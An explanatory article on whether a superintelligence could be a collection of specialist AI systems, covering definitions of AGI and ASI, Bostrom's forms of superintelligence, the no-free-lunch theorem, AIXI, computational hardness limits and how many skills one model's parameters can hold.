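# Superintelligence as a Collection of Specialists

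## What a collection-of-specialists superintelligence would be

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers often explain the idea by comparing such a system to an enormous staff of specialists, with a chemist, a tax lawyer, a bridge engineer and so on through every occupation, each faster and more skilled than any human in the same job. On this view, the system is broad because it contains many specialized skills, and it need not have a single general-purpose ability.

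The term "collection of specialists" can describe quite different machines. It could be one trained system that has all the skills, many running copies of that system that split the work between them, or separate systems that each have a different skill and some means of passing work from one to the next. These machines would differ in how fast they finish a job, how easily their parts share what they learn, and whether those parts act on the same aims.

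### AGI and superintelligence

In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) used "superintelligence" for an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them creative scientific work, wisdom and dealing with others. He did not specify how it would be built, so it could be a single digital computer, a number of connected computers or even cultured brain tissue.

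A newer definition, from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI company Google DeepMind, requires artificial superintelligence (ASI) to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This rules out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although each surpasses humans in its own domain. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first AGI will probably be superhuman at many things from the start, since current models already are, even though they lack generality. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged profile, meaning ability far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar.

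Genewein and colleagues make the bar for ASI concrete by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who all work on one problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of that size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work over the decade, and an ASI would have to outperform them within a single year.

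The human group's tools are fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a threshold relative to human performance would otherwise keep moving. A group free to use any tool could even build an ASI and give it the problem, in which case no machine would ever count as superhuman. The report also considers, but sets aside, a stricter test that a system passes once a large group of human helpers adds virtually nothing to its performance. It also discusses a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks but never above it. Such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but it would not meet the definition of ASI, so a full set of specialists does not qualify if each is only as good as a human specialist.

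### Models, instances and copies

Today's leading AI systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets these values through many small corrections, first on huge amounts of text and then on practice tasks. Afterwards the parameters normally stay fixed. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. It writes one token at a time, computing each from the tokens before it.

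The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and it serves as a kind of working memory. Instructions, documents and the model's own notes can affect the next token only while they are inside the window, unless training has already left a trace of them in the parameters. Human working memory holds about four or five chunks of information, according to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reprints a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

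An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. A company with many customers runs many instances from the same parameters. These instances share everything the model learned in training, but each has no access to the others' conversations unless someone passes text between them. An instance works as an agent when it pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running code or ordering a laboratory test.

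Such systems differ most from a human staff in that they can be copied. A university needs years to train each chemist, but an operator with enough computers can copy a trained model as often as needed. If the operator copies the model's memory state along with its program, the new instance keeps all the experience of the old one. Genewein and colleagues describe how this might produce specialists on demand. Developers would replay or simulate many lifetimes of experience to fine-tune one instance, or train it further on a narrower range of work. They would then start as many copies of the specialist as needed and could halt them later without irreversible loss.

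Copies can also share what they learn. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom describes a billion copies of one program synchronising their databases, so that each knows what the others learned during the previous hour. He adds that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems of human organisations. However, the example assumes the common goal, which copying the program does not by itself guarantee.

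Sharing also has technical requirements. Machines need a standard format to transfer memories directly, so two machines of different designs could not simply exchange them. Genewein and colleagues note that instances of the same model can share even the raw corrections to their parameters, but warn that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn good decisions from. Sharing is therefore easiest between identical copies, and specialists lose more of this advantage the more they differ from each other.

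### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could be "super". One is speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his illustration: a digital emulation of a human brain, running at ten thousand times the biological speed, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds up, since four hours multiplied by ten thousand is about four and a half years, but it assumes that a thesis requires only thinking. Experiments for a thesis on bacterial growth, for example, would still take as long as the bacteria took to grow.

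The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies are the closest existing thing. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because the work divides into human-sized pieces. But a corporation can't write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires.

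The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. AISafety.info gives the example that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to develop Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody has tested this, so the example is only an appeal to intuition. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom argues from comparisons with other animals and with people who lack a particular cognitive ability.

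The same guide compares speed and collective superintelligence. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only slightly sooner than one. A collective needs work that can be divided, its members have to spend time communicating, and it cannot produce a single item as fast as a comparable fast mind. The guide infers from this that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective can. It considers a group's diversity of knowledge as a possible counterexample, but argues that one fast system could try varied approaches at different times. Bostrom held that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they can reach the same results.

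The comparison with a staff of specialists draws on all three forms of superintelligence. The number of experts comes from the collective form, the claim that each works faster than any human comes from speed, and the claim that each is more skilled comes from quality. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others, since a system could run a million instances of middling skill, or it could be highly skilled but slow.

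The specialists can also be components of a single mind, where they improve the quality of its thinking. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, but humans find it easier than geometry because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. The book passage on the AI Impacts page suggests that an artificial mind with equally dedicated support for engineering, programming or business strategy would have big advantages over minds that have to use general-purpose thought for these subjects.

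### The comparison with many geniuses

The best-known version of the comparison comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The model can use a computer as a remote worker would and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The resources used to train it can also run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

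*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physical law permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. This argument does not predict what any particular machine will be like. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei gave his country of geniuses a population of 50 million, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The essay is not entirely consistent about their speed. One sentence refers to AI systems that operate hundreds of times faster than humans and also gives the country ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

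Even one million instances at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work every year, about fifty times the 200,000 person-years in the DeepMind comparison above. But that comparison concerns a single problem, and the labour counts in full only if the problem divides into enough pieces. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* doubted that even the output of human geniuses adds up this way. He noted that Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and produced Newton, and that by his own count significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. He cited no published data for his counts, and another participant remarked that they fit either explanation, so they are only a reason for caution about assuming that progress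 grows in proportion to the number of geniuses.

Fortune (2026) paraphrased the essay as describing a country with "the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Unlike 50 million laureates, who would each have had a different education, 50 million instances of one model share the same training and add only what each picks up in its own context. Amodei points out a different weakness in the analogy, that the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

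### One model, many copies or a network

Drug development shows how much depends on the arrangement. In outline, researchers choose a protein involved in a disease, design a molecule that acts on it, check the molecule for toxicity, and work out how to manufacture it. They test it on cells, then animals, then people, and analyse the results.

Suppose first that one instance of one model does all the intellectual work. It reads the literature, picks the protein, designs the molecule, plans the trial and analyzes the data. If some patients develop a rash, their records and the structure of the molecule may be in the same context, so the instance can connect the rash with one chemical group without anyone having to decide that the chemist should see the medical files. But a single instance takes the steps one after another, and the records of a long project may outgrow its context window.

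With many copies, the operator starts ten thousand instances of that model and gives each a different candidate molecule, so the screening stage takes one turn instead of ten thousand. The instances all have the same knowledge of chemistry and can pool their findings in a common format. But if the model learned something false in training about the toxicity of some family of compounds, all ten thousand instances will make the same mistake, and their agreement will be no stronger evidence than one instance's answer.

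A network of specialists resembles a pharmaceutical company. One system, like AlphaFold, predicts the shape of a protein, a second generates molecules, a third handles the statistics of dosage, another runs the laboratory robots, and a language model assigns the work. Developers can train each part on data suited to its job and replace it without changing the rest. This division of labour could get round the limits of any single design, such as the limited context windows and specialised training data that Genewein and colleagues mention. However, if a patient develops a rash, it is harder to explain than with a single system, because the system that designed the molecule doesn't receive patient records unless somebody has built that connection. Related work includes Eric Drexler's proposal to provide AI as separate services for bounded tasks and the idea of a "patchwork AGI", whose general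 ability arises from many narrower systems.

None of the arrangements makes cells grow or patients respond to treatment any faster. Amodei notes that tests on animals can take months, tests on humans often take years, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. He describes the AI as a virtual biologist who directs the whole research process, rather than the data-analysis tool that sceptics picture. But he acknowledges that a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten.

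The boundaries between these arrangements are not sharp. If developers fine-tune some copies for toxicology and others for trial design, the copies begin to turn into a network of different systems. Amodei's definition covers the whole range, from a single model, which might really be several interacting ones, to millions of copies with specialised subpopulations. Present practice is closer to plain copying. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial and may amount to giving a generalist model a different prompt, the written instructions at the start of its context. The gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

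This raises questions about breadth, speed and coherence. Researchers still dispute whether "general" intelligence is a meaningful idea, so it is unclear whether one system can be excellent at everything, or how many skills a single set of parameters can hold before they interfere with one another. Adding instances speeds up the screening of molecules but not a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous result, and signals have to travel further in a larger machine. Coherence is the degree to which a system's behaviour, across time and across its parts, fits one consistent set of aims, and neither shared parameters nor a shared task guarantees it. The consequences for people depend on all three, and on whether the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts on the aims its developers and users intend. Amodei would first want to know the intentions and goals of his imagined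 country, which presupposes that its fifty million instances have some in common.

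## Whether any system can be best at every task

An ideal collection of specialists would have an expert for every task, and no other system would outperform it on any of them. Such a collection is mathematically impossible if "every task" is meant literally. But the literal meaning includes a vast number of tasks that nobody would ever want done, and much of the dispute over general intelligence is about whether those tasks should count.

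### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known relevant result is the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. A search algorithm looks for good values of an unknown function by trying one input after another, without repeating any. If every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values counts equally, all such algorithms do equally well on average. An algorithm that does better than another on some functions must therefore do worse on others, and the differences cancel out.

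A simple example with two boxes shows why. Each box holds a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 on the first attempt. The boxes can hold (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1). Opening the first box succeeds with (1,0) and (1,1), and opening the second succeeds with (0,1) and (1,1), so each strategy works in two of the four cases. Experience doesn't help either, because whatever the first box holds, the second holds a 1 in one of the two remaining cases.

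If the case (0,1) is removed, opening the first box succeeds in two of the three remaining cases and opening the second succeeds in only one, so it is better to open the first box first. A searcher who finds a 0 there now also knows that the second box holds a 0, because (0,0) is the only case left, and can stop searching.

Real problems are much more like the reduced set. A thousand boxes have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible fillings, and nearly all of them look like a record of coin tosses. There are fewer than 2<sup>991</sup> descriptions of 990 bits or less, so fewer than one filling in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the plain list of its contents. In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring points usually have similar colours, which is why an image file can be far smaller than the raw list of its pixels. A system that relies on this regularity will do well on photographs and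 badly on random noise, but its poor performance on noise matters little in practice.

The theorem therefore has little bearing on how good one system could be across the tasks people actually have. It does show that a learner needs some assumptions about its problems, and that it does no better than blind guessing when all possibilities are equally likely.

### Intelligence averaged over all computable tasks

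In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of the DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure of intelligence that covers every computable task but doesn't count them equally:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is at most 1. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

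Suppose one environment has a 10-bit program and another has a 12-bit program, so their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other scores 3.7/4096, and an agent with the opposite results scores 1.3/4096. The first agent counts as almost three times as intelligent, although a plain average would put them level. The unequal weights also let the measure avoid the no-free-lunch result, because they build in the assumption that simple regularities are more common than complicated ones.

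Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then uses them to pick the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. Someone has to specify how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, since there is no uniquely correct weighting. But AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it will try something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely to increase its total reward.

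As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this weighting. But no agent, including AIXI, can get the highest reward in every individual environment. For example, an agent might have to make a final choice between two doors. In one version of this world, the left door leads to lasting reward and the right door to nothing, and in another version the outcomes are swapped. If AIXI has no clue in advance about which version it is in, a crude agent that always takes the door AIXI does not choose will beat it in one of the two.

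AIXI is also incomputable, as is the score itself, so no program can calculate either exactly. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell engineers how to build a combustion engine.

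AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot treat itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension that addresses this. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit. But in practice, a 100-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>.

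### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the concept on a podcast. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

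Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's score measures universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in all computable environments. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, which he thinks human brains have.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains could in principle compute anything, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We feel general, they say, because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

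An AI model can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions. There are 2<sup>(2<sup>44</sup>)</sup> ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of 44 yes-or-no inputs. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has fewer possible settings than that, so it can't represent most of these functions however long anyone trains it. Every finite machine has the same kind of limit, and nearly all the functions it misses are tables of answers with no pattern. Neither humans nor any AI will therefore be universal, but this argument gives no reason to think one is more general than the other.

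Hassabis's argument has a similar weakness. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything computable, and so could a patient person with enough paper. Being general in this sense doesn't show that a system can do anything well in a useful amount of time. The two sides are mostly arguing about what "general" means, and neither argument settles whether one system could outperform humans at everything humans do.

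Goldfeder and colleagues also give evidence about people that doesn't depend on counting functions. Walking and seeing feel easy to us because evolution made us good at them, but they are hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since programs that play far better are not particularly difficult to write. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people can't do at a high level. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that writers who call humans general have already defined generality in human terms.

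The chess example is strong evidence that humans are far from the best possible at many tasks. It is weaker evidence against generality, because Carlsen learned chess with a brain that evolved for other purposes and can also cook or learn a language, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people adapt remarkably well within the range of tasks they evolved for, but object to calling that range general.

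### Specialists against a single generalist

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, because any checklist of skills would keep growing. The paper leaves open what makes a task useful. This gap matters because anyone measuring learning speed still has to choose which tasks to test.

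Their case for specialization starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which they restate in terms of finite energy. A system that concentrates its energy on a limited set of tasks should beat one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task would shrink towards zero. They also cite biology, where an organism suited to many environments is rarely ideal for any one of them, and AlphaFold, whose designers tailored its training and structure to proteins. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either.

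The budget argument is separate from the theorem. It assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, which the theorem doesn't show. This is sometimes true, but a model that learns statistics for medical trials can use the same statistics for insurance, and a model that learns to read English can read about any subject. Experiments are needed to determine how much different skills help or hinder each other inside one set of parameters.

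The paper also allows that a broad system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour combining separate specialists into larger systems where necessary. So their argument is against a single undivided generalist and is compatible with a collection of specialists. Such a collection would do about as well on each task as its best member for that task, with some loss from passing the work along and from sometimes picking the wrong member.

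In practice, SAI is close to what other writers call superintelligence. If a system could quickly learn to beat humans at any human task, copies specialised in different occupations would together be superhuman in every occupation, even though no single copy was general.

Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialized algorithm, such as a large neural network, may do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark or a fixed set of benchmarks. But they write that as the set of tasks grows broader, AIXI is guaranteed to overtake more specialized algorithms eventually, provided it has seen all the same training data.

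This is a real result about learning methods, but it doesn't answer the budget argument, because AIXI has unlimited computation and the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues is about systems that don't. The guarantee also doesn't specify how broad the set of tasks must be before the general method does better, and that set could be far broader than anything people need. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. They warn that a strict cut-off would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they suggest a softer version in which such tasks count for more. They use the score to give some formal grounding to the question of what happens as the class of tasks widens, and don't take it literally.

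### Whether intelligence has a single scale

An older objection is that it makes no sense to rank minds at all. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it has put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. He also thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything would be passable at many jobs and excellent at none, like a Swiss army knife.

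Kelly is right that there is no agreed scale, and measurements of current models do show very uneven abilities, but one system can be better than another without a common scale. If a car is faster, safer, cheaper and roomier than an older one, we can call it better without deciding how much speed is worth how much safety. Only a trade-off would prevent a system from being better in every respect, and a design has to make trade-offs only when it is already as good as its resources allow. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb. A data centre doesn't have these constraints, so the brain's trade-offs don't show what a data centre would have to give up.

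Kelly's best analogy is with physical machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can beat any individual human at running, lifting or precision cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of artificial minds. But machines as a class are a collection of specialists, and that collection has already surpassed us at these tasks. People have also had little reason to combine a crane with a racing car, whereas software specialists can share a computer and exchange text.

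### Tasks that stay hard for every system

Some problems have no general solution for any computer, however intelligent. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a related limit. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

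Adding specialists doesn't avoid these limits, since a team of programs together with a rule for choosing between them is itself a program. Humans probably can't avoid them either. Genewein and colleagues mention one dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has suggested that understanding consciousness may require new and perhaps incomputable physics. Still, the halting problem rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers often prove that a particular program will stop.

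Other problems are solvable but may take impossibly long. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) explains the central question using Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether the two classes are the same was still publicly unsettled at the end of November 2026. Most experts believe they differ. If they do, no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP.

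One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a long list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three must hold". With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. For 100 variables, a computer that checks a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

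Even the experts' beliefs about such limits can turn out to be wrong. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent eventually grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's method takes roughly

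$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. The author of the post had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was dead. Both companies published versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, were helping to organize an independent review when AFP interviewed them for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

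The discovery barely changes what computers can do today. In OpenAI's formula, the factor that multiplies n shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, it is 1 at 65,536 variables and still about two thirds at 2<sup>100</sup>. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, a short item on an AI news site, says Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat brute force at 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables. The observable universe has only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The result also doesn't settle P versus NP.

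A month later, AI models produced a claimed proof that another task stays hard. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant in fewer than a thousand multiplications, but nobody has found a comparable one for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes an Anthropic paper claiming that none exists, at least among methods that use only additions and multiplications. Lean accepted the proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statements capture everything the paper claims, and Anthropic's documentation stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof. If the proof holds, the limit applies to every future AI.

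### Why worst-case limits often don't matter

Hardness results of this kind usually concern the worst case. Calling a problem NP-hard describes how the work of finding exact answers to its most difficult examples grows as the examples get larger. Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size is NP-hard, but an ordinary computer solves a newspaper's nine-by-nine puzzle almost instantly. A delivery company can also use a route through 500 addresses that is 1% longer than the shortest possible one. Genewein and colleagues point out that practical methods, including approximate ones, often need far less computation than the worst-case bounds suggest.

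Goldfeder and colleagues point out that classical planning problems, in which a system has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, quickly become intractable in the worst case. A specialist can avoid this by restricting the situations it handles. But a broad system can use the same restrictions if it recognizes what kind of problem it faces, so the difficulty of planning is a stronger argument for specialized methods than for separate specialized machines.

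Encryption is the main exception, because its designers look for problems whose typical examples are hard. Basu and Sabin note that much of modern encryption depends on such problems. Even for encryption, a proof that P equals NP might not yield a shortcut fast enough to use, and a proof that they differ would not rule out a new shortcut for breaking one particular code.

Chaotic systems such as the weather set a different kind of limit, because predicting them depends on precise measurement as well as computation. Small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another twenty. A superintelligence could still use the available data better than people do, or forecast averages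 and probabilities where exact prediction fails.

Genewein and colleagues also list physical limits such as the speed of light, but they say these constraints don't make it easy to predict whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain.

### Best possible, or better than humans

A system could be better than humans at everything humans do without being the best possible at everything, which would require matching every conceivable rival on every task. The best chess programs, for example, have been beating world champions for many years, but nobody can prove that any of them is the best possible, because nobody has worked out what perfect play looks like from the opening position.

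The two boxes show why the weaker standard can be achievable when the stronger one isn't. When all four cases are possible, each strategy does worse than the other in one case. If (0,1) is ruled out, opening the first box wins in (1,0) and ties in the other two cases. Similarly, one system could match or beat people on every task in a limited set, even though the no-free-lunch theorem prevents it from doing so over all possible tasks. Humans can't solve the hard problems either, such as the halting problem or forecasting the weather a year ahead.

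Even the weaker standard fails if taken literally. A careful adult can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, however intelligent the opponent. The DeepMind report's definition of ASI allows for such cases by requiring superiority on "virtually all" tasks.

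## How many skills share one model

A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, but many of them affect several skills at once. Training doesn't divide them into one block for law and another for chemistry. A new skill may therefore build on an old one, compete with it or damage it. The budget argument for specialised AI assumes instead that effort spent on one skill is lost to the others.

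### How skills overlap in a network

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers that each add to it. The layers contain many small units called neurons, which respond when the vector matches some pattern. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. One feature might mark a passage as French, and another a sentence as negated. Features let skills share parameters, because the network can use the same negation feature to read a contract, a drug label or a bug report.

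A network has far more useful features to represent than it has neurons. It fits them in through superposition, representing each feature as a direction in its vector space and letting the directions overlap slightly. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/100, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The network can therefore represent many more than 10,000 features, but the overlaps add some noise. If 100 other features are active at full strength, the noise adds up to about 0.1, which is small next to a signal of 1. With 2,500 active, it reaches about 0.5, and the network starts to make errors about which features are active.

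Unrelated skills may therefore be easier to store together than related ones. Chess positions and tax returns rarely appear in the same sentence, so the model's features for them are rarely active at the same time.

### Interference, forgetting and transfer

Skills can also interfere with each other during training. Take a toy model that outputs w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are the parameters. Both parameters start at 0. The first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Each correction changes both parameters by the same amount, so training ends with both at 1.

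Suppose the second task is to output 1 when a is 1 and b is 0. The model already does this without training on it, which is an example of transfer. If the second task instead requires an output of 0 for the same inputs, training on that task alone pushes w₁ down to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the output on the first task falls from 2 to 1. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The model could have done both tasks with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, and training on a mix of examples from both would have found those values.

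Developers of large models mix subjects throughout the main training run for the same reason. The danger returns in post-training, when they train the finished network further on narrower material. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by importance in successive saved versions of three openly published model families. Rankings from neighbouring versions correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 during the main training run and at more than 0.99 during post-training. Post-training therefore seems to adjust existing skills more than it replaces them, although a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that every fact survives. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint from the company Pine AI, cites 2025 research in which models' recall of small facts declined over successive stages of fine-tuning.

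Limited space can also encourage transfer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of models on datasets of different sizes. The models memorised individual examples until they were full, and on larger datasets they began to replace memorised details with reusable patterns. This can save a lot of space. For example, a list of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers takes about 16 million bits, while a method for multiplying is short and also works for four-digit numbers.

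### Knowledge stored per parameter

To measure how much a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and trained models on their biographies. They drew birth dates, birth cities, universities, degree subjects and employers at random, so a model couldn't work out one fact from another, and they could calculate from its accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many sizes and several designs. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

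At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 250 gigabytes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts one of these biographies at about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. A trillion-parameter model could hold about 42 billion of them, or five for every person alive. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can use to answer questions, and these facts take less space than the sentences that express them.

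Other experiments give different figures. Morris and colleagues used sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

| Experiment | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 10<sup>12</sup> parameters |
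|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 250 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 125 GB |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 98 GB |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost five, so the number depends on the data and training as well as the network. They also come from small models. The random-token models whose capacities Morris and colleagues list have fewer than seven million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model has more than 100,000 times as many.

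How much a model can hold also depends on how precisely its finished parameters are stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost no knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 8-bit models were using a quarter of the theoretical maximum for facts, so a better design could store at most four times as many in the same space.

### How a mixture of experts works

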